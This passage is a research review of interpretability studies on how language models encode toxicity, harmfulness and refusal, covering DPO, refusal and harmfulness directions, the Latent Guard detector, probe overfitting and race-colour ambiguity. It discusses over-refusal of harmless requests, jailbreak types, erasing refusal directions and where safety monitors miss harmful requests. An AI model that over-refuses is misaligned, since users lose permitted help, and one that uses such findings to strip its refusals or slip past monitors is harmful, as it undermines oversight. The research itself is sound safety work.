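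The size and direction of a neuron's change were almost uncorrelated with how closely its value vector matched the toxicity direction (the correlation was at most 0.004 in any model). Yang and colleagues conclude that the changes look largely random. This makes it hard to see DPO as a precise edit to the model's concept of toxicity.

They also tested whether small distributed changes could reduce toxicity, without using any activations from the trained models. They took the 55 per cent of neurons that best matched the toxicity direction and raised or lowered each one's activation by 1 per cent, whichever should reduce toxicity. This made all four models at least as harmless as DPO had, though their continuations of Wikipedia text matched the originals somewhat less well. Small changes across the network are therefore enough to suppress toxic text, but this doesn't prove that DPO works the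 same way.

Yang and colleagues correct the claim that DPO works mainly by reducing the activity of a few toxic neurons. They agree with the earlier study that DPO hardly changes the weights and leaves the model able to write abuse. Their own analysis has a similar weakness because it treats toxicity as a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, for strong swearing, milder insults and sexual terms, about three-quarters of the value vectors pointed towards at least one of them and away from another.

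### Other models and training methods

Later work supports the view that toxicity isn't confined to one part of a model. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, compared how five models with up to 3 billion parameters respond to toxic and neutral prompts. In Qwen2.5, the difference was largest in the first few feed-forward layers, while in Llama-3.2-3B a related measure pointed to late layers. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports poor results from adapting an existing unlearning method to toxicity and instead uses a method that acts on several layers.

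Another line of work describes DPO as a form of steering. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference training teaches models "to Behave, not to Believe". *MetaSteer* (2026) draws on that paper to explain the mathematics. For a choice between two next tokens, the difference in log-probability is $h \cdot (e_+ - e_-)$, where $h$ is the final activation and $e_+$ and $e_-$ are the output vectors of the good and bad token. The most direct way to favour the good token is therefore to move $h$ in the direction $e_+ - e_-$. But each pair of tokens has its own direction, so one steering vector can only approximate training on thousands of varied replies.

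Training methods also differ in how they change a model's activations. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six methods to three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters and trained probes to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. In two of the models, the probes did worse after DPO. They did better after GRPO, the group-based reinforcement learning method from the mathematics experiments, and after KTO, which learns from single replies marked good or bad. They did about the same after PPO.

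The probes' losses after DPO don't seem to come from general damage to the models. One of the two models, Llama-3.2-3B, scored slightly higher on a chat benchmark after DPO, rising from 6.33 to 6.45. However, these probes measured general preferences rather than toxicity, and all three models had already been through instruction training. The result is a reason not to assume that findings about DPO apply to every kind of avoidance training, or that DPO leaves internal encoding intact.

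### From writing abuse to recognising it

None of this shows that a model can identify toxic text when asked. A toxic neuron's key responds to contexts in which an abusive word is likely to come next, rather than to abuse itself. For example, "You are such a piece of" triggers swearing although it contains no swear word. The infestation post is hateful throughout, but it might never trigger a neuron that promotes swear words.

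The probe is better evidence about recognition, because it classified comments that people had written. But its 94 per cent accuracy was measured on GPT-2 before DPO. Although DPO barely changed the weights, those changes were enough to halve the model's toxicity, so the probe might not be as accurate afterwards.

DPO's effect on the probe depends on whether DPO shifts the activations for all text equally. If it adds the same offset $\delta$ to every post's activations, the score from a probe with weights $w$ changes by $w \cdot \delta$ for every post. The posts keep their order, so the model still encodes the difference between hateful and harmless ones, although a fixed cut-off might now miss many hateful posts. If the offset is larger for hateful posts, it could move them closer to the harmless ones and make them harder to tell apart. Lee and colleagues measured the offset on prompts that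 tend to elicit abuse, but without a comparison with harmless text, we can't tell whether the offset is the same for both.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested probes after DPO. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, to reply less toxically to toxic comments, and its share of toxic replies fell from 23 to 11 per cent. They used probes to predict from the activations which of the model's replies were toxic. Probes trained before DPO ranked a toxic reply above a harmless one 87 per cent of the time, and new probes trained after DPO did so 77 per cent of the time, which Wehner and Fritz regard as a substantial loss. When they used a probe instead of a text classifier to choose the preferred replies for DPO, the figures were 94 and 93 per cent.

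These results suggest that DPO can weaken internal encoding and that the choice of training pairs matters. But they come from a single noisy training run, and the probes classified the model's own replies, which training had changed. The toxic replies that remained may have been milder and harder to detect. The new probes also did worse than the old ones, although a probe fitted to the trained model should do at least as well if it has enough examples. The new probes may have had too few toxic replies to train on.

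A better test would use the same human-written posts before and after DPO, including pairs like the infestation post and the rat complaint. Researchers could train probes on both versions of the model, then ask each version whether each post is hateful and compare the probabilities of "yes". This would show whether DPO had changed how the model encodes hatefulness internally, how well it distinguishes hateful posts from harmless ones, or both. A third copy, trained with DPO for the same number of steps on preferences unrelated to toxicity, would show how much of any change came from DPO in general.

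To test whether the model recognises abuse using some of the same machinery it uses to write it, the researchers would also have to intervene while the model is judging posts. They could remove the offset from the DPO-trained model, or patch the four groups of neurons in the original one, and see whether its judgements change. If patching made the original model both less abusive and worse at spotting hate, the two abilities would share some machinery. If the model became less abusive but judged posts as well as before, this way of suppressing abuse would not have affected recognition. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models would suit this test better than GPT-2 Medium, which is probably too weak to judge posts reliably.

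## Whether models hold harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Researchers have run a test of this kind on refusals by changing a model's activations while it judges whether a request could cause harm. The test grew out of a question that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues left open in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They found that refusal in each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, depended largely on a single direction in the residual stream. Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

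Arditi and colleagues computed the direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Because a chat model refuses nearly all the harmful requests in such a set and answers nearly all the harmless ones, this difference mixes up whether a request is harmful with whether the model is about to refuse it. The direction could represent harmfulness, which then leads to refusal, or it could represent only the refusal. They named it after its effect on behaviour and acknowledged that it might represent something like harm or danger.

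If the direction represents harmfulness, refusal training acts on a signal that the forum operator's model could also use to sort posts. If it represents the decision to decline, a model could refuse very reliably and still be poor at identifying harmful content. To find out which, researchers need requests where harmfulness and refusal don't coincide, such as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

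### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds of request for three open models (Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B). Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy, or how to sever one's employment with a company.

Chat software wraps the user's message in a template, with markers that show where the message ends and the reply should begin. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template, just before the reply. Activations at both positions can carry information about the whole request, because attention lets each token draw on everything before it. The closing markers seem to matter for refusal in particular. When the researchers left them out, the share of harmful requests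 that the models refused fell from 100 to 85 per cent in Llama 2, from 96 to 59 per cent in Llama 3 and from 98 to 81 per cent in Qwen2.

At each position and layer, the researchers averaged the activations over harmful requests that the model refused and over harmless ones that it answered. They then scored every other request by which average its activations $h$ were closer to:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}})$$

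As an invented example, suppose the options question has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the harmful average and 0.62 with the harmless one at the end of the request. Its score is −0.12, which puts it with the harmless requests. If the similarities at the end of the template are 0.66 and 0.55, its score there is 0.11, which puts it with the refused requests. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern on average in all three models.

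| | End of the request | End of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answers | Closer to the harmful requests | Closer to the answered requests |
| Harmless request that the model refuses | Closer to the harmless requests | Closer to the refused requests |

The pattern at the end of the template appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. The researchers also tested the neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the request grouped both kinds of mismatched request by harm in all three models.

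The refused harmless requests contain words such as "strangle" and "kill", so a signal that only responded to alarming words would have grouped them with the harmful requests. But their source may partly explain why they were grouped with the harmless ones. They came from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests with alarming wording, and the harmless average also included XSTest requests that the models answered. A shared style could have made the two groups look similar at the end of the request, but it wouldn't explain why the refused ones are grouped with the harmful requests at the end of the template.

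The evidence from harmful requests that the models answered is weaker. Such requests were scarce, and the researchers seem to have included some that a model answers only when the closing markers are missing in the measurement at the end of the request. The model normally refuses those, so it is less surprising that their activations resemble those of other refused requests. There were also exceptions to the averages. In Llama 2, many, but not all, of the harmful requests that the model answered had positive harmfulness scores. Zhao and colleagues call the score the model's "belief" about harm, although it only measures how similar some activations are to others.

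### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

The grouping doesn't show that the model uses either signal. To test whether it does, Zhao and colleagues used the averages to compute two directions for steering the model. The *harmfulness direction* is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages at the end of the request. The *refusal direction* is the difference between the refused and answered averages at the end of the template.

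Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94 per cent with the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Refusals alone therefore can't distinguish the directions. A model might refuse because its activations now resemble those for a harmful request, or because the steering produces refusals directly.

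After each request, the researchers asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding a direction to a harmless request should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly" if the direction represents harmfulness, but leave it at "No" if the direction represents a tendency to decline.

| Request | Steering | Effect on the answer |
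|---|---|---|
| Harmless ("No" without steering) | Add the harmfulness direction | Changes towards "Certainly" |
| Harmless ("No" without steering) | Add the refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful ("Certainly" without steering) | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Changes towards "No" |
| Harmful ("Certainly" without steering) | Subtract the refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

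The results are clearest for Qwen2, and Zhao and colleagues report similar ones for the other models and for other wordings of the question. These results are hard to explain if the refusal direction represents harmfulness, because adding it would then have made the models answer "Certainly".

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers steered with the harmfulness direction only on the tokens before the question, but with the refusal direction on the whole prompt, including the question and the template. The refusal direction had almost no effect on Qwen2's answers when they applied it to the request alone. When applied to the whole prompt, it may act directly on the choice of answer rather than on the judgement behind it. Subtracting it from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", although nothing had made those requests more harmful.

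This complicates the interpretation of the refusal direction more than that of the harmfulness direction. Changing the activations for the request altered the model's answer to a later question, so the model must have used the changed activations to answer it. However, Zhao and colleagues had to adapt the question to each model because small models sometimes responded to the original request instead. That gave them some freedom to choose a wording that worked.

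In the single-author preprint *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the steering with mixed results. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed 33 per cent of the answers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In Llama-3.1-8B it changed 23 per cent at first, but none in a stricter test that compared it with random directions of the same length. This control matters because a large enough change to the activations in any direction might alter an answer. The causal evidence is therefore reasonably good for Qwen models and doubtful for Llama.

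Other studies also find the two directions far apart. In a model that handles English and several Indian languages, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a weak harm signal in the middle layers and a much larger change accompanying refusal in the late layers. The cosine similarity between the two directions never exceeded 0.10. The languages shared the harm signal, but the model refused more readily in some than in others. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and that a similar structure appears in five model families.

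A low cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself that two directions have different functions, because most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, the similarity between two random directions is typically around 0.016. Zhao and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. This shows that the directions differ, but only interventions can show that they affect the model's behaviour differently.

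### Where the two signals come from

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the harmfulness signal persists when a model stops refusing. They fine-tuned a model on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant replies, until it began answering other harmful requests. The harmfulness scores of those other requests hardly changed, regardless of the number of training examples. GPT-2 similarly kept its toxic neurons after DPO changed its behaviour.

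The refusal direction also survived the fine-tuning, with only a slightly weaker effect. So the result may reflect how little a few hundred examples change inside a model more than anything particular to harmfulness. The fine-tuning also removed refusal rather than teaching it, so the experiment shows that a model can stop refusing and still encode harmfulness, but not whether learning to refuse had created that encoding.

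Reblitz-Richardson followed Olmo 3 through 25 stages of training and measured, at each stage, a small set of directions that separate text with moral content from neutral text. After the first 1,000 steps of pretraining, these directions had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with their form at the end of training, and this rose to 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and preference training and reinforcement learning barely moved them further. The refusal direction, by contrast, had a similarity of only 0.155 with its closest precursor in the base model. For unrelated directions with realistic activations, the similarity would usually be below 0.07.

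This supports the idea that models learn the concepts in pretraining and later training connects some of them to refusal. However, Reblitz-Richardson describes the early signal as "moral comprehension", which seems too strong. A network can distinguish a story with a moral from a neutral text by its subject matter. Distinguishing the infestation post from the rat complaint is harder because the two share much of their vocabulary.

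The study also tested how much refusal in Olmo 3 depends on this moral content. It used matched pairs of requests that lead to opposite moral judgements, and copied activations from one request to the other. Copying only the 16 strongest directions of moral content reproduced 66 per cent of the full effect on the model's moral judgement, but only 24 per cent of the full effect on refusal. Refusal therefore seems to depend mostly on other information. However, the study used only 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for its overall comparison of the two effects included zero.

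Reblitz-Richardson erased the refusal direction and then measured how well the models judged moral questions. Olmo 3's score changed by only 0.02. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while erasing random directions left it at about 75 per cent. Refusing and judging therefore appear to share some internal mechanisms in Llama. An operator who switched off refusals so that a model would moderate content more willingly might lose little accuracy with Olmo 3 but a good deal with Llama.

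### A detector built from the harm signal

If the harmfulness signal stays accurate even when the model responds wrongly, developers could use it to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that does this, called Latent Guard, from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It computes the harmfulness score at the end of a request, averages it over the layers, and labels the request harmful if the average is positive. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from Meta.

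The tests used requests that each model had handled wrongly, including three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get a model to answer a harmful request). Each table cell gives the percentage of requests that Latent Guard labelled correctly, followed by the percentage for Llama Guard 3.

| Requests | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but the model refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
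| Harmful, but the model answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Jailbreak: nonsense suffix | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Jailbreak: persuasive wording | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreak: role-play template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |

Latent Guard was more accurate in 11 of the 15 comparisons and tied in one, despite having so few examples. The results for refused harmless requests also support the claim that a model can over-refuse without mistaking the request for a harmful one. The evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals is weaker for harmful requests that the models answered without a jailbreak. The harmfulness signal identified 94 per cent of these requests in Llama 2 but only 55 per cent in Qwen2, so it was also wrong in nearly half of Qwen2's failures.

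Latent Guard did worse on text from new sources. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the Qwen2 version caught 34 per cent of the unsafe texts and passed 80 per cent of the safe ones, compared with 47 and 93 per cent for Llama Guard 3. The Llama 2 version caught 73 per cent of the unsafe texts but passed only 35 per cent of the safe ones, so it flagged most texts of both kinds. Over-flagging may also explain some of its high scores in the table, although it correctly labelled all of the refused harmless requests.

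The most relevant test for the forum operator is a moderation dataset from OpenAI that includes hateful text. Llama Guard 3 caught 75 per cent of the texts in the hate category, the Llama 3 version of Latent Guard caught 42 per cent, and the Qwen2 version caught 40 per cent. The Qwen2 version gave its lowest harmfulness score to an antisemitic passage about capitalism, which, like the infestation post, contains no slur or request. Zhao and colleagues point out that most texts in this dataset aren't clear instructions, unlike the examples used to build Latent Guard.

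Adding a few harmful examples from the same dataset, such as 50 sexual texts, raised accuracy on hateful text above 90 per cent for both versions. If sexual texts were enough to improve hate detection this much, the detector's errors probably came from the unfamiliar kind of text rather than a lack of information about hate. But the results for this dataset cover only harmful categories, so they don't show how many harmless texts the improved detector would flag.

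A single harmfulness direction may also be too crude. In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues computed a separate direction for each kind of harm. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the others, while the corresponding refusal directions averaged 0.89. They then subtracted different harmfulness directions from requests in the hate category and asked the model whether the requests could cause harm. Subtracting the category's own direction changed every answer to "No". Subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed only 32 per cent of answers, and subtracting the average direction over all categories changed 52 per cent. The operator would probably do better with a detector built from hateful posts than with one built from harmful requests in general.

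Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof and caution that models larger than 8 billion parameters may encode harm and refusal differently. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) later found that a 31-billion-parameter model's internal harm signal was weaker on the harmful requests it answered than on those it refused. The two signals can therefore fail together, and monitors can miss the same harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

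### When perfect accuracy means nothing

Zhao and colleagues found the detector's weakness only because they tested it on unfamiliar text. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) shows how misleading a probe can be without such a test. Frank studied political censorship in nine open models from five developers, most of them Chinese. His main prompt set had 24 questions on six topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, such as Tibet and the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, and 24 matched questions on other topics.

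Frank's probes distinguished the sensitive questions from the others with 100 per cent accuracy in all nine models, at every layer he tested. This is not strong evidence that the models encode political sensitivity, because probes for distinguishing food from technology also reached 100 per cent. When Frank shuffled the labels at random, the probes still reached 100 per cent at almost every layer of the one model he tested this way.

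The reason is that the probe had far more adjustable weights than examples. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, it looks for a vector $w$ that satisfies

$$x_i \cdot w = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 48,$$

where $x_i$ is the activation vector for prompt $i$ and $y_i$ is its label. That is 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Unless the activations for some prompts are exact combinations of those for others, there is a solution for any set of labels. The forum operator could label 48 posts by tossing a coin and still get a probe that classifies all of them "correctly".

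Accuracy becomes informative when researchers test the probe on prompts it wasn't trained on. Frank trained probes on five of the sensitive topics and tested them on the sixth, rotating through all six. Average accuracy ranged from 93.8 to 100 per cent across eight models. With shuffled labels, accuracy on held-out prompts was about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The activations therefore contain something that the sensitive topics have in common.

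The matched questions weren't about the Chinese Communist Party, so a probe could do well by detecting that a question concerns Chinese politics, whether or not the model encodes it as sensitive. The probe scored 99.0 per cent on Phi-4-mini, although Microsoft had no obvious reason to train that model to censor these topics, so the signal doesn't seem to depend on censorship training. A hate probe built from forum posts could also learn to detect the topic. If most of the hateful posts are about migrants and most of the harmless ones aren't, the probe may flag a news report about the families on the street along with the infestation post.

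### Frank's account of detecting, routing and generating

Frank divides the process into three stages. *Detection* is the internal encoding of a topic. *Routing* is the learned connection between the topic and a policy, such as answering factually, refusing or repeating the official line. *Generation* is writing the reply under that policy. On this account, training after pretraining mostly changes routing and leaves detection intact. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that refusal could change while the harmfulness signal stayed the same.

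The models' replies fit this account. Probes had similar success in all the models, but the models behaved very differently. When asked sensitive questions in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B used the party's framing 94 per cent of the time, while Zhipu's GLM-4-9B answered accurately 88 per cent of the time. GLM-Z1, also from Zhipu, refused some sensitive questions in Chinese, but it clearly had the information to answer them, because it answered every question on the same topics in English, including those about Tiananmen.

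Frank also cites Yi-1.5-9B, which never refused a sensitive question in English, as an example of detection without routing. But Yi isn't among the eight models in his held-out results, so the evidence that it detects such questions isn't strong enough to support his account.

To test whether the political signal affects behaviour, Frank removed the corresponding direction in four models. He reports that three of them then answered factually. But the improvement was small. Of 32 replies across those three models, 15 were accurate before the intervention and 17 after, while evasive replies fell from 6 to 4. Most replies hadn't been evasive to begin with, so there was little censorship to remove.

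The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but got its facts wrong. In 39 per cent of replies it described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and in another 20 per cent it gave the wrong date. Only 1 per cent of replies were accurate. Frank concludes that this model's political direction also carries factual knowledge, so removing the censorship damages the knowledge too. If a model's direction for hate worked like this, suppressing it to prevent hateful writing could also remove what the model needs to recognise hate.

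The strength of the intervention may have contributed. Frank changed the activations $h$ using

$$h' = h - \alpha (h \cdot v)\, v,$$

where $v$ is the political direction, with length 1. The part of the activations that lies along $v$ is then multiplied by $1 - \alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would remove it, but Frank used values from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B. At 8, where refusals disappeared, this part of the activations became seven times as large and pointed the opposite way. That could disrupt a model even if its knowledge and its censorship were separate. Strength can't be the whole explanation, though, because Frank also intervened on the model's direction for safety refusals and got no wrong events.

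With only 48 prompts, small differences between the models mean little. Qwen3-8B's average of 97.9 per cent, for instance, appears to be one misclassified prompt short of a perfect score. Frank also chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results. When he averaged over a fixed range of middle and late layers instead, GLM-4-9B scored 79 per cent rather than 95, and Phi-4-mini 83 rather than 99.

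His follow-up tests showed that results from small samples can be unstable. In an early comparison with eight prompts per condition, one commercial model appeared to censor Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often than matched Western ones. With 32 prompts, the gap was 9 points. For Yi, the cosine similarity between the political and safety directions was 0.83 with eight pairs of safety prompts and 0.06 with 120. He recommends using at least 60 to 90 pairs to compare directions. He also presents the three stages as a way to describe his results, not as separate parts that he observed inside the models.

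### From an internal signal to a verdict

These studies give good evidence that some open models of moderate size encode harm separately from the decision to refuse, at least for requests like those the researchers used. They provide much less evidence on whether the models' verdicts are right. Zhao and colleagues came closest by asking models whether a request could cause harm, but they used the question to measure how steering changes the answer. A direct test would compare a detector's labels with the model's plain answers on the same forum posts. If the detector were more accurate on posts from a new source, the model would have information about hate that it wasn't using in its verdicts.

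A model can also encode everything it needs to classify a text and still refuse to do so. When Frank tried 20 models as judges of replies about sensitive Chinese topics, some refused to classify them. Refusal varied between generations of models from the same developer, with one generation answering, the next refusing and the one after that answering again. A detector like Latent Guard avoids this problem because it uses the model's activations from before the reply starts. But the forum operator could build one only for a model whose activations are accessible, and it would score each post without identifying the words that make the post hateful.

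## A case in which alignment training weakened recognition

The clearest evidence that training can change a model's concepts, as well as how the model uses them, comes from *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025). They studied Llama 3 with prompts in which "black" and "white" could refer to either race or colour. They concluded that the aligned models treated the words as colours, while the base models kept both meanings open. The aligned model was also more likely to link "black" with weapons, guilt and other bad things. Training may leave other concepts alone, since a harmfulness signal can survive fine-tuning that stops a model from refusing.

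### Direct questions and word association

Psychologists distinguish the stereotypes people endorse when asked from the associations revealed by how they pair words. Sun and colleagues adapted tests of both for language models. In one explicit prompt, they state that one colour word is more related to "grenade" and the other to "walkman", and ask how much the model agrees. In the matching implicit prompt, they list "walkman" and "grenade" and tell the model to write "black" or "white" after each, using each word once. The two prompts are similar in length, wording and answer format. The full set of 9,232 prompts covers three stereotypes, which portray Black people as bad, guilty or armed.

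An unbiased model should score 0 per cent on the explicit stereotypes, by rejecting all of them, and 50 per cent on the implicit prompts, by pairing "black" with the negative word half the time.

| Llama 3 70B | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit bias | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment therefore nearly eliminated bias in answers to direct questions but greatly increased it in word association. When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's implicit bias was only 38.5 per cent. When they told it to consider black and white purely as colours, the figure was 93.6 per cent, almost the same as without the instruction. These results were the first sign that the model was treating the ambiguous words as colours.

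The pairings also may not be racial. English speakers associate black with mourning and white with innocence, so a model that pairs "black" with "sorrowful" may be repeating colour symbolism. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever somebody could plausibly read it as racial. That standard is sensible for judging how the output might affect readers, but a pairing can meet it even if the model doesn't associate Black people with grenades.

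The scoring may also account for part of the increase. Under the paper's definition, any answer that doesn't show the stereotype counts as zero, which would include answers that ignore the task. Base models are more likely to give such answers because they haven't been trained to follow instructions. If a fifth of the base model's answers were unusable, its score of 64.1 per cent would mean that about 80 per cent of the usable answers showed the stereotype. Refusals could likewise have lowered the aligned model's score for names.

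### Testing whether the words mean race or colour

To see how the models encode "black" and "white", Sun and colleagues used activation patching on the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They asked the model whether the word "something" refers to race or color, and recorded the probability of each answer. They then ran an association prompt, copied the activations for "black" or "white" from one layer, and used them to replace the activations for "something". If the copied activations carry a racial meaning, the answer "race" should become more likely.

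They repeated this for every layer and averaged the changes in probability. The *race-blind score* is the difference between the two averages:

$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{color}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

Suppose patching raises the probability of "color" by 0.13 on average and lowers that of "race" by 0.06. The score is 0.13 − (−0.06) = 0.19, which indicates a colour reading. A negative score indicates a racial reading, and zero means patching favoured neither reading.

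| Model and type of prompt | Names | "Black" and "white" | "Black" and "white", purely as colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, implicit | −0.038 | −0.022 | −0.022 |
| Base, explicit | −0.042 | −0.051 | −0.030 |
| Aligned, implicit | −0.345 | 0.188 | 0.189 |
| Aligned, explicit | −0.334 | 0.005 | 0.096 |

In the aligned model, the ambiguous association prompts scored 0.188, nearly identical to the prompts that were explicitly about colour. The two sets of scores were also strongly correlated across layers (0.944). Names scored −0.345, so the model could encode race when the context made it clear. Sun and colleagues infer that the aligned model reads "black" and "white" as colours in the ambiguous prompts, and that its safeguards against racial bias therefore don't activate.

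The base model's scores are much harder to interpret because they are close to zero in every condition, even for names and for prompts that say the words are colours. A test that worked on the base model should have separated those two conditions clearly, as it did in the aligned model. Sun and colleagues take the base model's score of −0.022 to mean that it encodes both readings about equally, but the copied activations may have had little effect on how it answers a multiple-choice question. The patching results are therefore good evidence about how the aligned model encodes the words, but weak evidence that alignment caused it to encode them that way.

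A second test, on the 70-billion-parameter models, provides more support for a change. Sun and colleagues had each model describe its own activations for "black" and "white" by inserting them into a prompt, then counted the descriptions that concerned race. On the association prompts, the average count was 96 for the base model and 25 for the aligned one. However, the aligned model wrote its own descriptions, so it might have mentioned race less often because it had learned to avoid the subject. The count also fell on the explicit prompts, from 130 to 52.

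### Making the model read the words as race

If the colour reading causes the bias, pushing the model towards the racial reading should reduce it. Sun and colleagues tested this on the aligned 8-billion-parameter model in two ways.

The researchers first took the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them into the association prompts, ten layers at a time. Implicit bias fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. The link between "black" and weapons weakened most, from 90 to 57.5 per cent, and the link with guilt least, from 100 to 82.5 per cent. Substitution reduced bias most in the early layers, such as 5 to 14, and had little or no effect after layer 18. This pattern makes sense if early layers determine a word's meaning and later layers build on it.

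The experiment lacks a control in which the substituted activations have nothing to do with race, such as activations from a phrase about paint. Any change that garbled the two words would push the model's choices towards chance (50 per cent), and the fall from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent is consistent with this. Garbling might also do more harm in early layers, because more of the network's processing comes after them.

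Sun and colleagues' second method was to fine-tune a small set of added weights on 431 examples in which an ambiguous sentence about black and white receives a reply about race. Implicit bias fell from 97.3 to 42.4 per cent, slightly below the unbiased level. Training only the first 20 layers worked just as well, while training only the last 12 reduced it to 58.7 per cent.

This effect is much larger, but the examples taught the model more than a word's meaning. One reply says that Black and White employees often experience workplace policies differently because of corporate bias. A model trained on hundreds of such replies may become less biased because it has learned what a fair-minded answer about race looks like. Its explicit bias also fell, from 61.1 to 11.5 per cent when only the early layers were trained.

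### Two model sizes and one explanation

That 61.1 per cent is a problem for the explanation. The contrast between explicit and implicit bias comes from the 70-billion-parameter model, whose explicit bias was 8.1 per cent, but the patching and both interventions used the smaller model, which agreed with most of the stereotypes even when asked directly. According to Sun and colleagues, recognising race activates a model's safeguards. The smaller model's safeguards seem to have been weak to begin with, so it isn't clear how much making race more visible could have activated them. But the substitution experiment reduced bias without any new training, so the model must have been able to respond differently to words it read as referring to race.

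Alignment did not remove the concept of race either, since names still evoked it strongly. A model can keep a concept and apply it to fewer inputs. For the forum operator, the model would still be worse at recognising hateful posts, because people who write them often choose words they can later claim were innocent.

Jessica (2024), in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a statistics blog, offers a simpler explanation for the results of an earlier study of word association in chat models. Fine-tuning changes a model's responses to inputs like those in its training data, but isn't guaranteed to change its responses to inputs that look different. On this view, the training doesn't carry over to word-association puzzles because developers used other kinds of prompt, regardless of what the model takes "black" to mean. This would explain why implicit bias persisted after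 alignment, but not why it increased or why names reduced it in the same kind of puzzle.

Sun and colleagues tested only Llama 3 (2024) and only one pair of ambiguous words. Newer models often reason before answering, and *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such reasoning lowers bias on some association tasks. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or a reply, so the closest evidence comes from studies of related questions.

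### Related evidence from other models

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, found a concept that did survive alignment training. They gave models sentences with no stated gender, such as "My friend is a nurse", and compared what the models wrote next with how strongly their activations linked each profession to women or men. They then fine-tuned three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on over 12,000 examples chosen to reduce gender bias. The models wrote fewer stereotypes, but the links remained in their activations. A prompt asking for a description in the style of the 1950s brought the stereotypes back.

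This design avoids two weaknesses of *Aligned but Blind* because it measures behaviour and activations in the same models and varies only the training against bias. But the three models had already been through alignment training, and associating nurses with women is different from choosing between two meanings of a word. The two results could both be right if training leaves stereotypes in place while making a model less likely to notice that an ambiguous text is about a sensitive group.

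Ambiguous images provide a closer parallel. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four models pictures of workers whose gender wasn't visible. When the models had to guess, they called hairdressers male in 88 to 97 per cent of the pictures. Yet for hairdressers and several other occupations, the activations in the middle layers leaned female, and this signal faded in the last layers.

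In the one model whose base version the researchers examined, most of the signal's fading was already present before alignment, and alignment strengthened it. The pattern also doesn't look like a general tendency to ignore gender, since male associations grew stronger towards the output. The effect Sun and colleagues found appears much earlier in the network, so the two studies may have found different mechanisms.

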